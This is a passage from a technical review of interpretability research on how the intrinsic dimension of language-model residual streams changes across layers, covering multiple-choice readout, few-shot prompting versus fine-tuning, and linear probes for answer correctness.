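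This could happen if a late layer adds a component along the direction that separates A from B, with a size that depends on the model's confidence in its answer. If this component varies much more between questions than anything else does, it dominates the distances and the estimate falls towards 1, even if the other directions are unchanged. This is the earlier example of the stretched strip, with the letter direction as its length.

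Separating the A answers from the B answers alone wouldn't be enough. With 1,000 COPA questions and balanced answers, each group has about 500 points, so all 40 neighbours used to estimate the dimensionality can come from the same group. The estimate then describes variation within that group, and moving the groups further apart doesn't change it.

Research on how models choose letters makes the idea plausible. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined attention heads that raise the correct letter's score in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A low-dimensional subspace captured these heads' output for the usual labels but worked poorly for other labels. At least part of the late computation therefore seems to use a few directions tied to particular letters.

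The prompt format also affects how a model represents the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended prompts for the same concept, such as finding an antonym, in Llama 3.1 70B. For the same concept, the outputs of attention heads that matter causally in both formats were nearly orthogonal from one format to the other. The study didn't measure dimension, but it is a good reason not to assume that results on lettered options carry over to open-ended questions.

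The letter format can't fully explain the final-layer estimates, which range from 9.4 to 30.3, far above the one or three dimensions that the choice itself requires. The number of options doesn't determine them either. In Llama-2-13B, the highest estimate (26.3, on COPA) and the lowest (12.6, on Rotten Tomatoes) both come from two-option tasks.

Dimensionality also falls from the middle peak on ordinary text, where the model isn't choosing a letter. Osman and colleagues found the middle peak whether neighbouring passages ended in the same noun or in different ones, so a shared last token isn't responsible for the fall either. The multiple-choice format is therefore more likely to affect the depth and timing of the late fall than to create it. It might remove the second peak that some models show near the output on ordinary text, if that peak comes from preparing many different next words.

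A good control would ask the same model the same questions in two ways, once with a letter as the answer and once with the answer itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour task would be a good starting point, because all their models got every question right in the open version. Both versions would list the same options and end in the same token, differing only in the instruction about what to write. If the stream's dimension fell equally far in both, the letter would not be the cause. If most of the fall disappeared when the model had to write a colour, the published curves would mainly reflect the format.

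This comparison needs enough questions per answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues had 105 test questions, or about ten for each of the ten colours and about 26 for each letter. An estimator that uses 20 neighbours would have to mix colours in the open version but could stay within one letter in the multiple-choice version, so the two estimates would describe different things, for the reason that Osman and colleagues give. With 1,000 questions, there would be about 100 per colour, and both estimates could stay within groups that share an answer.

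Changing the answer symbols would test whether the fall in dimension accompanies readout. When Wiegreffe and colleagues relabelled the options of the same questions as Q, Z, R and X, OLMo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the right symbols only in later layers, so the answer became readable later. If the fall in dimension accompanies readout, it should move to later layers too. If it stays where it was, the two probably coincide on ordinary multiple-choice questions only because both happen in the second half of the network.

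## How prompt examples and fine-tuning change the late layers

The two main ways to make a model better at a task are putting worked examples in the prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, and fine-tuning, which trains the weights on labelled examples. If dimension falls in the late layers because the model is converging on its answer, both methods should change those layers similarly when they produce similar accuracy. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, made the first detailed comparison and found large differences.

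The researchers tested Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion) and Mistral-7B on 9,181 MMLU questions from 57 subjects. The prompts contained zero, one, two or five examples. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The training set was 1,065 or 1,439 other MMLU questions, depending on the model, and the fine-tuned models were tested without examples. Llama-3-8B answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly with neither examples nor fine-tuning, 65.1% with five examples and 64.8% after fine-tuning.

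### Finding clusters by density

Doimo and colleagues grouped the last-token vectors at each layer with density-peak clustering, which uses no labels and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It has four steps:

1. For each question, find the distance $r$ to its 16th nearest neighbour. The density there is $\rho = k/(N\omega_d r^d)$, where $k=16$, $N$ is the number of questions, $d$ is the layer's intrinsic dimension (estimated with GRIDE) and $\omega_d$ is the volume of the unit ball.
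2. Mark a question as a peak if it has a higher density than all 16 of its neighbours and isn't among the 16 neighbours of any denser question.
3. Assign every other question to the same cluster as its nearest denser neighbour.
4. Find the densest point on the border between each pair of adjoining clusters. If a peak isn't significantly denser than that point, merge the two clusters.

The number of clusters depends partly on the estimated dimension. Increasing the radius by 10% lowers the density by a factor of 1.5 in four dimensions, but by a factor of 4.6 in 16. For the same distances, a higher estimate therefore makes density peaks stand out more, and fewer of them merge. So if the number of clusters drops at the layers where dimension falls, that isn't fully independent evidence of a change, separate from the fall in dimension.

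To compare the clusters with subjects or answer letters, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It counts the pairs of questions on which two groupings agree, because both put the pair together or both keep it apart. With $A$ agreeing pairs out of $P$, and $E$ expected by chance,

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{A-E}{P-E}.$$

Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

### Subject clusters and answer clusters

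In Llama-3-8B, intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention sublayer to a peak around layer 16 of 32. The peak was 14 without examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. Dimension then fell sharply over the next three layers in every case. Across the six models, the curves were similar in the early layers whatever the prompt or training, and diverged from the middle of the network onwards. The peak was less distinct in the Llama-2 models and absent in Llama-2-7B, but their clusters still changed at mid-depth.

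Although the early curves are similar, the questions are arranged very differently. Without examples, the ARI between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27. With five examples, it reached 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B, all well before the middle of the network. At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. Clusters for related subjects, such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, were close together. Fine-tuning did not produce these clear subject clusters.

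Some of this grouping may come from early layers responding to shared wording. The pool of examples has only five questions per subject, so all five-example prompts on the same subject would contain the same examples in different orders. Using examples from other subjects would show how much of the grouping depends on the question itself.

After the middle layers, fine-tuning had a stronger effect than prompt examples. In layers 20 to 30 of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters contained more than 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the questions in these clusters shared their cluster's most common answer letter. When the model was given five examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, a single cluster contained 70% of the questions in the last layers. Fine-tuning also changed the late layers more than the early ones. When Doimo and colleagues compared each question's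 nearest neighbours before and after training, the overlap fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17.

The ARI with answer letters can look low even when the clusters are clear, because the model often chooses the wrong letter. Suppose the clusters matched the model's chosen letters perfectly, the four letters were equally common and errors were spread evenly. With accuracy $a$, the ARI between the clusters and the *correct* letters would then be

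$$\left(\frac{4a-1}{3}\right)^2.$$

The table compares this value with the measured ARI. The paper's captions differ on whether the comparison uses correct or predicted letters, but the fine-tuned results fit correct letters well.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Measured ARI | ARI if clusters matched the chosen letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | fine-tuning | 64.8% | about 0.25 | 0.28 |
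| Llama-3-8B | five examples | 65.1% | below 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | fine-tuning | 59.9% | about 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | five examples | 62.1% | below 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3-70B | fine-tuning | 79.0% | about 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-70B | five examples | 78.5% | 0.35–0.40 | 0.51 |

The two smaller models therefore answer about equally well with prompt examples as with fine-tuning, but only fine-tuning groups their late representations by letter. A model can produce the right letter without forming clusters because the vector only has to be on the correct side of the unembedding's boundary, whereas density-peak clustering also needs a sparse region between the groups. Doimo and colleagues give the same explanation and add that more confident predictions move the vectors away from the boundary. In Llama-3-70B, five prompt examples were enough to produce fairly clear answer clusters.

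They also report in the appendix that dimension in the late layers was lower in the configurations whose last-layer clusters agreed better with the answer letter. They interpret this as a sign that a model needs fewer features once it starts to encode its answer. This is their most direct evidence for compression towards the answer, but it comes from comparing curves across a few configurations. Llama-3-8B also doesn't clearly fit the pattern. After the sharp fall, its dimension kept declining when the prompt contained examples, but the paper says it rose again in the "0-shot models". If that includes the fine-tuned model, which was also prompted without examples, then dimension rose late in the model with the clearest answer clusters.

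### Compact representations of a task

*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025; titled *From Compression to Expression* in the version published in 2026) describes compression in the early layers and expansion in the later ones, which sounds like the reverse of the dimension profile. The paper studies how a model identifies the task that the examples in its prompt demonstrate. For example, the model should give the next letter after "a → b, b → c, c →", but a capital letter after "a → A, b → B, c →".

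They used five letter tasks, such as copying a letter or giving the previous one, and five list tasks, such as giving a list's first item or its length. Each task had 100 prompts, normally with 15 examples each. At each layer, they computed the task-distance normalised variance (TDNV) from the last-token vectors:

$$\mathrm{TDNV} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t'\neq t}\frac{v_t+v_{t'}}{2\,\lVert m_t-m_{t'}\rVert^2}$$

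Here $m_t$ is the average vector for task $t$, and $v_t$ is the average squared distance of that task's vectors from $m_t$. TDNV is low when vectors for the same task are close together and vectors for different tasks are far apart.

TDNV fell through the early layers and rose through the later ones in DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the main model, and in Llama-3, Pythia and GPT-J. It followed the same U-shape in Mamba, so the pattern doesn't require attention. Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, had a flat curve when randomly initialised and developed the U-shape during training.

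Jiang and colleagues also took the last-token vector at each layer from a prompt with examples and a dummy query, then inserted it into a run that contained only a new query. If the model then performs the task on the new query, the vector encodes the task in a usable form, and researchers call it a task vector. Task vectors worked best at the layer where TDNV was lowest. Accuracy with the final layer's classifier, essentially the logit lens, began to rise rapidly at that layer. The model therefore seems to identify the task first and write the answer in the output's format later.

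Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, found a similar order in classification tasks with examples in the prompt. Representations of different classes became separable in the early layers and aligned with the output in later ones. This fits Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' finding that trained probes succeed at earlier layers than the logit lens does.

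Larger models had a lower minimum TDNV and performed better, although this comparison covered only Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Adding examples lowered TDNV at every layer. Replacing up to 40% of the examples with wrong ones had little effect on accuracy, but the U-shape disappeared when all of them were wrong. An error late in the prompt did more damage than an early one, probably because fewer correct examples followed it.

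A simple model of attention explains why more examples help. Suppose an attention layer averages $K$ independent contributions from the examples and one from the query. The query's weight is $1/(K+1)$, so as $K$ grows, the average moves from the vector for a prompt without examples towards the ideal task vector. Going from 4 examples to 15 reduces the query's weight from 1/5 to 1/16. Random differences between sets of examples also average out, with a variance roughly proportional to $1/K$. Jiang and colleagues measured approximately these rates in the most compact layer. When they repeated existing examples instead of adding new ones, neither accuracy nor TDNV changed much, as expected for examples that aren't independent.

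The late rise in TDNV is harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the model taking in the query and preparing different answers. But they say the letter tasks use a fixed query, so every prompt for a task would have the same correct answer, and preparing that answer should keep the task's vectors together. Their later analysis refers to averaging over different queries, so the set-up isn't entirely clear. TDNV could also rise because the task averages move closer together, even if no task's vectors spread out. Plotting the numerator and denominator of TDNV separately would distinguish these explanations.

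### How spread and dimension can change in opposite directions

Both accounts can be correct because TDNV measures the spread within tasks relative to the distance between tasks, while intrinsic dimension measures how many directions affect the distances between neighbours. A cluster of any size can vary in many directions or only a few.

Suppose a model receives many prompts for each of four equally common tasks. The table describes three layers with invented but consistent numbers.

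| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the task averages | −3, −1, 1 and 3 along one axis | corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions | the same tetrahedron |
| Variance within each task | 5, along one perpendicular direction | 0.1, split equally over ten other directions | 6, split equally over the tetrahedron's three directions |
| Mean TDNV term per pair of tasks | 0.75 | 0.0125 | 0.75 |
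| Participation ratio of all the prompts | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Intrinsic dimension from near neighbours | about 1 | about 10 | about 3 |

The tetrahedron's corners are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any two corners differ by 2 in two coordinates, so their squared distance is 8. In the middle layer, the task averages contribute a variance of 1 along each of three axes, and the prompts add 0.01 along each of ten others, or 0.1 in total. Each TDNV term is therefore $0.1/8 = 0.0125$, and the participation ratio is $3.1^2/(3+10\times0.01^2) \approx 3.2$.

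From the early to the middle layer, the spread within each task falls from 5 to 0.1, while both measures of dimension rise. A nearest-neighbour estimator gives about 10 because a prompt's neighbours are in the same tight cluster, which spreads equally in ten directions. In the late layer, the prompts spread out again, but along only three directions. TDNV rises while intrinsic dimension falls, so researchers could call this change an expansion or a compression, depending on which they measure.

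The subject clusters in Llama-3-8B are a partial real example, because they were already clear in the early layers, while intrinsic dimension was still rising towards its peak. However, neither study measured both quantities on the same prompts, and the classes differ. Jiang and colleagues compare tasks with different rules, whereas the answer to every MMLU prompt is a letter. Late MMLU representations can therefore cluster by answer even if the vectors in Jiang and colleagues' experiment no longer group by task.

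### Conflicting results on fine-tuning

Janapati and Ji also compared prompt examples with LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 training examples per dataset. Across eight datasets and four models, representations had a higher intrinsic dimension with at least five examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning, which left the dimension close to that of the original models without examples. Doimo and colleagues instead found that intrinsic dimension peaked highest after fine-tuning. The two findings conflict even for the same model and benchmark, Llama-3-8B on MMLU.

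The choice of examples may explain part of the difference. Janapati and Ji drew different random examples for each prompt, which adds variation unrelated to the question. Doimo and colleagues used a small pool of examples, which makes prompts on the same subject much more alike. Janapati and Ji also used the TwoNN estimator, while Doimo and colleagues used GRIDE with the 16th and 32nd neighbours. Repeating both measurements with one fixed set of examples for every question would separate the effect of the examples from that of the estimator.

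Janapati and Ji found that, over 15 passes through the fine-tuning data, dimension sometimes fell at first but generally rose later, and changed most in the late layers. Large gains in validation accuracy sometimes came with a fall in dimension, so neither a rise nor a fall reliably indicates better answers. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 52% to 76%, although dimension generally stayed close to its original level across the experiments.

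The effect of adding examples also depends on how many the prompt already contains. Dimension fluctuated up to about five to ten examples, then levelled off or fell. In five of six experiments, it was highest at or near the number that gave the best accuracy. (The lower dimension that Joshi and colleagues found with few-shot prompts was mainly in the last MLP output.)

*Less is More* (2025) found that fine-tuning lowered local intrinsic dimension on the training dataset but not on unrelated text. The study fine-tuned RoBERTa to fill in missing words, so the result concerns adaptation to a kind of text and doesn't show convergence on a labelled answer.

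The clearest collapse of representations onto answers comes from a much simpler task. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B pairs of numbers below 100. A straight line divided the possible pairs into two classes, which were given the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". With 200 examples per class, prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on new pairs. After fine-tuning, the model's internal vectors pointed in two opposite directions by the middle layers, one for each label, whereas with examples in the prompt they remained varied throughout the network.

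LoRA produced a weaker collapse than ordinary fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues used LoRA, as did Janapati and Ji, so their results may understate how much full fine-tuning compresses the late layers. The collapse persisted when Confavreux and colleagues froze the unembedding, so it doesn't depend on training the output directions. They measured angles between vectors rather than intrinsic dimension. The model answered about equally well with and without the collapse, so strong compression by label isn't necessary for a correct answer.

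### Later stages of post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to make it follow instructions. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed the stages of this training in Tülu-3.1-8B, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the effective rank of last-token vectors at the final layer.

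Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on sample responses and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses. It then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. On competition mathematics, this last stage made the model more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. Lower effective rank therefore accompanied a narrower range of answers, though one sequence of training stages can't establish that the lower rank caused the narrowing.

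These results don't show whether the late fall became steeper, because the post-training comparison covers only the last layer. Kim's measurements inside the MLPs suggest that the overall profile changes little. Further training of Qwen2.5-7B on code changed its unevenness by 0.1%, and further training on mathematics changed it by 4.8%. *GRRR* (2026) reports that the weights also keep almost the same singular values after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The dimension of the representations could still change, because training can rotate the directions that the weights act on without changing the singular values.

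Li and colleagues also tested whether the directions with the most variance are enough to answer questions. When they kept only the top ten in Pythia-1B, accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%, so the model hardly needed them for this test.

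## Dimension at the layers where correctness can be probed

Answers can be labeled correct or incorrect in any question format. Researchers give a model a question together with a correct or incorrect answer, then train a probe at each layer to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Because the model isn't choosing a letter, a fall in dimension can't be due to the small number of possible letters. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such a probe with a dimension estimate across the layers of 11 models.

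### Eleven models on TruthfulQA

The models come from the GPT-2, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and have 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of each answer, trained a linear probe on some of the questions and tested it on the others. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer higher than a random incorrect one.

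AUC at each model's best layer was between 0.80 and 0.97. The best layer was the last one in the three GPT-2 models, but 46% to 75% of the way through the larger models.

They estimated intrinsic dimension with the maximum-likelihood estimator, using 5 to 20 neighbours and pooling correct and incorrect answers. The estimate fell from between 20 and 55 in the early layers to between 8 and 12 at the best layer. The GPT-2 models illustrate the trend:

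| Relative depth | GPT-2: dimension | GPT-2: AUC | Medium: dimension | Medium: AUC | Large: dimension | Large: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3 | 0.632 | 32.1 | 0.614 | 41.2 | 0.598 |
| 25% | 18.7 | 0.648 | 24.6 | 0.652 | 28.9 | 0.661 |
| 50% | 14.2 | 0.704 | 18.3 | 0.691 | 21.4 | 0.722 |
| 75% | 11.5 | 0.670 | 12.1 | 0.738 | 14.7 | 0.768 |
| 100% | 8.9 | 0.772 | 8.3 | 0.799 | 11.8 | 0.812 |

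Cho and colleagues call the fall monotonic, but they also report a peak at 10% to 20% of depth, which measurements at these five depths would miss. AUC doesn't always rise as dimension falls. In the smallest model, both fell between 50% and 75% of depth.

Overall, the correlation between dimension and AUC was −0.43, so dimension accounts for only 18% of the variance in AUC. Within each GPT-2 model, the five depths in the table give a much stronger correlation, between −0.83 and −0.99. But almost anything that changes steadily with depth would correlate with AUC in these models, including the layer number. The larger models don't follow this pattern because their AUC peaks in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.92 at layer 16, then fell to 0.87 by the last.

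Dimension can also change a lot without improving the probe. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in the last few layers, possibly in preparation for the unembedding, but AUC didn't improve. The best layer for the probe was 23, before the expansion began.

The paired answers might cause part of the fall in dimension. Suppose a vector's 19 log ratios average 0.05, which gives an estimate of 20. If one of its neighbours, the other answer to the same question, moves to half the distance of the 20th neighbour, the estimate drops to about 12 even though the other distances are unchanged. This could happen in the middle layers if the last token's vector encodes more of the shared question there. Estimating the dimension with only one answer per question would test this.

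Cho and colleagues conclude that the orientation of the directions matters more than their number. Their transfer experiments are better evidence for this than the 18%, since the other 82% could come from anything that differs between models and layers. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher. The TruthfulQA probes failed because their direction was almost perpendicular to the HaluEval direction, with an absolute cosine of 0.08.

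Only a few directions seem to matter within each dataset. Cho and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the label, and got the best results on TruthfulQA with two to eight of them. With 32 directions, AUC in GPT-2 fell to 0.62 from a peak of 0.76. Adding directions can't remove information, so the probe must have been overfitting to the limited number of labelled answers.

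### The paraphrase control

A probe might recognise the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers instead of their correctness. To test this, Cho and colleagues took each answer and made four more versions of it by adding openings such as "The answer is:" and "Simply put,". At the best layer of Qwen2-7B, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17.4 times the variance between versions of the same answer.

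A probe trained on the original answers then reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The same model scored about 0.94 on unchanged answers to new questions, so rewording lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. Cho and colleagues report a larger drop of 7.2% because they compare 0.926 with 0.998, the score on the training answers.

However, the control changes only the opening of each answer. The rest stays the same, including the last token, where the probe reads the vector. The result rules out that the probe relies on how an answer begins, but it could still use other differences in wording. Length alone doesn't explain the probe's accuracy, because a probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54.

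### Why separation and dimension can change independently

Suppose correct and incorrect answers form two clouds whose centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart along one axis. Within each cloud, positions along that axis follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The answers also vary along many other axes, independently of correctness and of their positions along the first axis.

The best linear probe ignores the other axes. Take one random correct answer and one random incorrect one. The difference between their positions on the first axis has mean $\Delta$ and variance $2s^2$, so the probability that the probe ranks them correctly is

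$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of other axes doesn't appear in the formula. The table sets $s$ to 1.

| Layer | Distance between class means | Other axes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 30 | 0.86 |
| Dimension falls, separation unchanged | 1.5 | 10 | 0.86 |
| Dimension unchanged, separation improves | 3 | 30 | 0.98 |
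| Dimension rises, separation improves | 3 | 60 | 0.98 |
| Dimension falls, separation worsens | 0.5 | 10 | 0.64 |

The starting distance is realistic. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. At the best layers, the class means were 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart along the line between them. This direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, but it alone gave an average AUC of 0.83. Removing it lowered the AUC to 0.50.

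Cho and colleagues got the same result in five models. Erasing one direction in each lowered the AUC from 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5. A layer can therefore lose nearly all of its linear readout while its dimension barely changes.

In real models, the other directions aren't independent of the first. Suppose the first axis holds the signal plus noise, and a second axis holds a copy of the noise. A probe can subtract one from the other and classify every answer correctly. If a later layer removes the second axis, the dimension falls by one and AUC drops to 0.86. For normal clouds with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the relevant quantity is

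$$D = \sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the vector between the two means, and AUC is $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$. The other directions do help in practice. In Lee, Seo and Lim's experiments, a classifier that took covariance into account raised the average AUC from 0.83 to 0.92, and a regularised probe that used all the directions reached 0.95.

A fall in dimension can still help a probe trained on few examples, because it leaves fewer irrelevant directions to overfit. Learning to read out the answer would then take fewer examples, even if the best possible linear map performed no better.

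An experiment on model-written answers comes close to the third row of the table. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, noticed that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes repeating or contradicting itself. They compared vectors from the end of the whole output with vectors from the end of its first sentence. On PsiLoQA, one of their five question sets, stopping at the first sentence raised the ratio of between-class to within-class variance from 0.0016 to 0.0340 and AUC from 0.79 to 0.92, while intrinsic dimension at the selected layers changed little. The AUC figures come from small MLP probes, but the variance ratio doesn't depend on a probe. The experiment shows that separation can improve without a fall in dimension, but it doesn't show how often this happens between layers, because it changed the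 token position and not the layer.

### Best layers in quantized models

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) also looked for the layers where probes work best, using three instruction-tuned models with weights stored at 4-bit precision. Each dataset had up to 400 questions or claims with supplied answers, about half of them correct. The table gives the best block (layer) for a linear probe.

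| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) | Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 blocks) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 13 | 16 | 19 | 0.90–0.92 |
| HaluEval | 15 | 18 | 19 | above 0.99 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 17 | 14 | 20 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Synthetic facts | 32 | 18 | 17 | above 0.99 |

Aiersilan reports that probes peak at 40% to 90% of depth. On the three natural-language datasets, linear probes did best in a narrower range, from 41% to 71%. The upper end of the wider range comes from an MLP probe on HaluEval, which did best at block 25 of Qwen with an AUC of 0.998. The linear probe had already reached 0.997 at block 19. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' probes did best on ARC questions at similar depths.

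The choice of best block on the synthetic facts is arbitrary, because AUC is close to 1 across several late blocks. The dataset also seems too easy. It uses 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, with one true and one false statement for each. That gives 156 different items, so a set of 400 must contain repeats unless the wording varied, and a probe could have memorised some of the test items.

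The peaks in the other datasets are also only approximate. Each test set is a held-out fifth of the data, about 80 items, so an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Cho and colleagues tested the same version of Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA and found the best layer at 23, seven layers later than Aiersilan did. Differences in precision and data may have contributed, but AUC probably changes little over these layers. Dimension can change much more over the same range, so its value at the best layer depends partly on which of several layers with nearly equal AUC happened to score highest.

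Aiersilan also divided the distance between the class means by the spread within the classes. This ratio rose through the early blocks and levelled off in the middle-to-late blocks, around where the probes peaked. The distance between the means grew faster than the spread within the classes, so the ratio rose because the classes moved apart, not because each class contracted. Aiersilan didn't estimate intrinsic dimension, so the results can't show whether dimension was falling at the same time.

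### Answers that the model writes itself

In most of these experiments, the model reads an answer it didn't write, and the probe uses the vector after the answer ends. At that position, the late layers prepare whatever comes after the answer. A decline in late-layer AUC therefore doesn't show that the model loses information about an answer it is about to give.

The results also carry over poorly to answers the model generates. In Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues' detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers to commonsense questions but only 0.688 on the model's own answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee, Seo and Lim tested the TruthfulQA direction derived from supplied answers on generated answers, and it did no better than guessing.

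Earlier work on generated answers suggested a closer link between dimension and correctness. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), Yin, Srinivasa and Chang had Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They estimated the local intrinsic dimension around each answer's last-token vector from 500 neighbours, and treated answers with lower values as more likely to be correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, this method had average AUCs of 0.75 and 0.76, better than the uncertainty measures they compared it with.

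Averaged over answers, local dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The AUC curve had a similar shape but peaked one or two layers later, so even here the most informative layers were close to the peak in dimension, not at the end of the fall. Within a layer, correct answers had lower dimension than incorrect ones, but correct answers were easier to detect in layers with higher average dimension.

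Later studies didn't reproduce the strong predictions. Wang and colleagues got average AUCs of 0.53 and 0.56 with newer Llama and Mistral models. On TriviaQA, which both studies used, the method's AUC was 0.77 in the original work with Llama-2-7B and 0.50 with both newer models. Cho and colleagues got between 0.51 and 0.58 on supplied TruthfulQA answers, even though they chose the direction of the prediction to favour the method. However, they used only 20 neighbours, and Yin and colleagues had found that using more improved the result.

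The studies also labelled answers differently. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, which penalises long answers. Wang and colleagues used exact matches and a language model as judge. Some of the original signal may have come from the form of the answers rather than their correctness. Whatever the reason, local dimension used without labels now looks like a weak predictor of correctness, and trained probes do much better.

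Wang and colleagues used dimension to choose the layer at which to train a probe. Their TwoNN curves often had one peak in the middle layers and a higher one near the output, and probes worked best near the first peak. They therefore chose the earliest peak, unless the curve then climbed steadily to a higher value over the next few layers. With vectors from the end of the whole output, probes at the chosen layers had average AUCs of 0.73 for Llama and 0.85 for Mistral, compared with 0.68 and 0.81 at the layer with the highest dimension.

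Choosing the layer by a probe's validation loss worked almost as well, with averages of 0.73 and 0.85. The comparison leaves out the simpler rule of always using the middle layer. In Lee, Seo and Lim's experiments on supplied answers, the middle layer's AUC was only 0.011 below the best layer's, so a dimension peak may be useful mainly because it is usually near the middle.

Wang and colleagues find that probes work best near a peak in dimension, while Cho and colleagues find that they work best after dimension has fallen substantially. Both groups tested the same versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but they used different datasets, sources of answers and dimension estimators, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Running both estimators and a linear probe on the same set of vectors would show whether the best layer moves relative to the peak or only the dimension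 curve changes.

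## What the unembedding reads from the residual stream

Trained probes often recover an answer from layers where the logit lens still performs at chance, because the lens can use only the directions in the unembedding matrix. When a model chooses between answers A and B, its preference depends on the difference between their logits,

$$\ell_A-\ell_B=(u_A-u_B)\cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the normalised last-token vector and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the unembedding directions of the two letters. A layer can hold the answer along any direction perpendicular to $u_A-u_B$ without changing which letter the lens ranks higher.

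Later layers can make the answer readable without changing the dimension, by rotating the direction that encodes it towards $u_A-u_B$. Suppose the last-token vectors vary along 30 perpendicular axes, with a variance of 1 on each. The first coordinate is +1 when the answer is A and −1 when it is B, and the others are random noise. The unembedding reads only the second coordinate. As in the earlier two-coordinate example, a linear probe is always right, but the lens is right only half the time.

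Suppose later layers rotate the vectors by an angle $\theta$ in the plane of the first two axes. The second coordinate becomes $\pm\sin\theta + z\cos\theta$, where $z$ is the noise. The lens is then right with probability $\Phi(\tan\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares rotation with two other changes.

| Change in the later layers | Lens accuracy | Probe accuracy | Participation ratio |
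|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 30 |
| Rotation by 45° | 84% | 100% | 30 |
| Rotation by 90° | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| Adding three times the first coordinate to the second | 99.9% | 100% | 10.3 |
| Deleting 20 of the axes that neither method uses | 50% | 100% | 10 |

A rotation also leaves TwoNN and matrix-based entropy unchanged. The last two changes lower the participation ratio by about the same amount, but only one makes the answer readable through the lens.

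Layers only add to the residual stream, but they can still rotate a vector in it by adding the difference between the rotated vector and the original. This difference is zero outside the plane of rotation, so the update has at most two dimensions, while the stream keeps all 30. This could contribute to the low dimension that Joshi and colleagues measured in late MLP outputs.

### Variation relative to the predicted token

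Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured both dimension and alignment with the unembedding. The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and uses last-token vectors. Its most constrained prompt set has 224 versions of 14 questions with one-word answers, such as "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?" At each layer, Guda splits every vector into four perpendicular parts:

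1. P is the projection onto the unembedding direction of the token that the model finally predicts.
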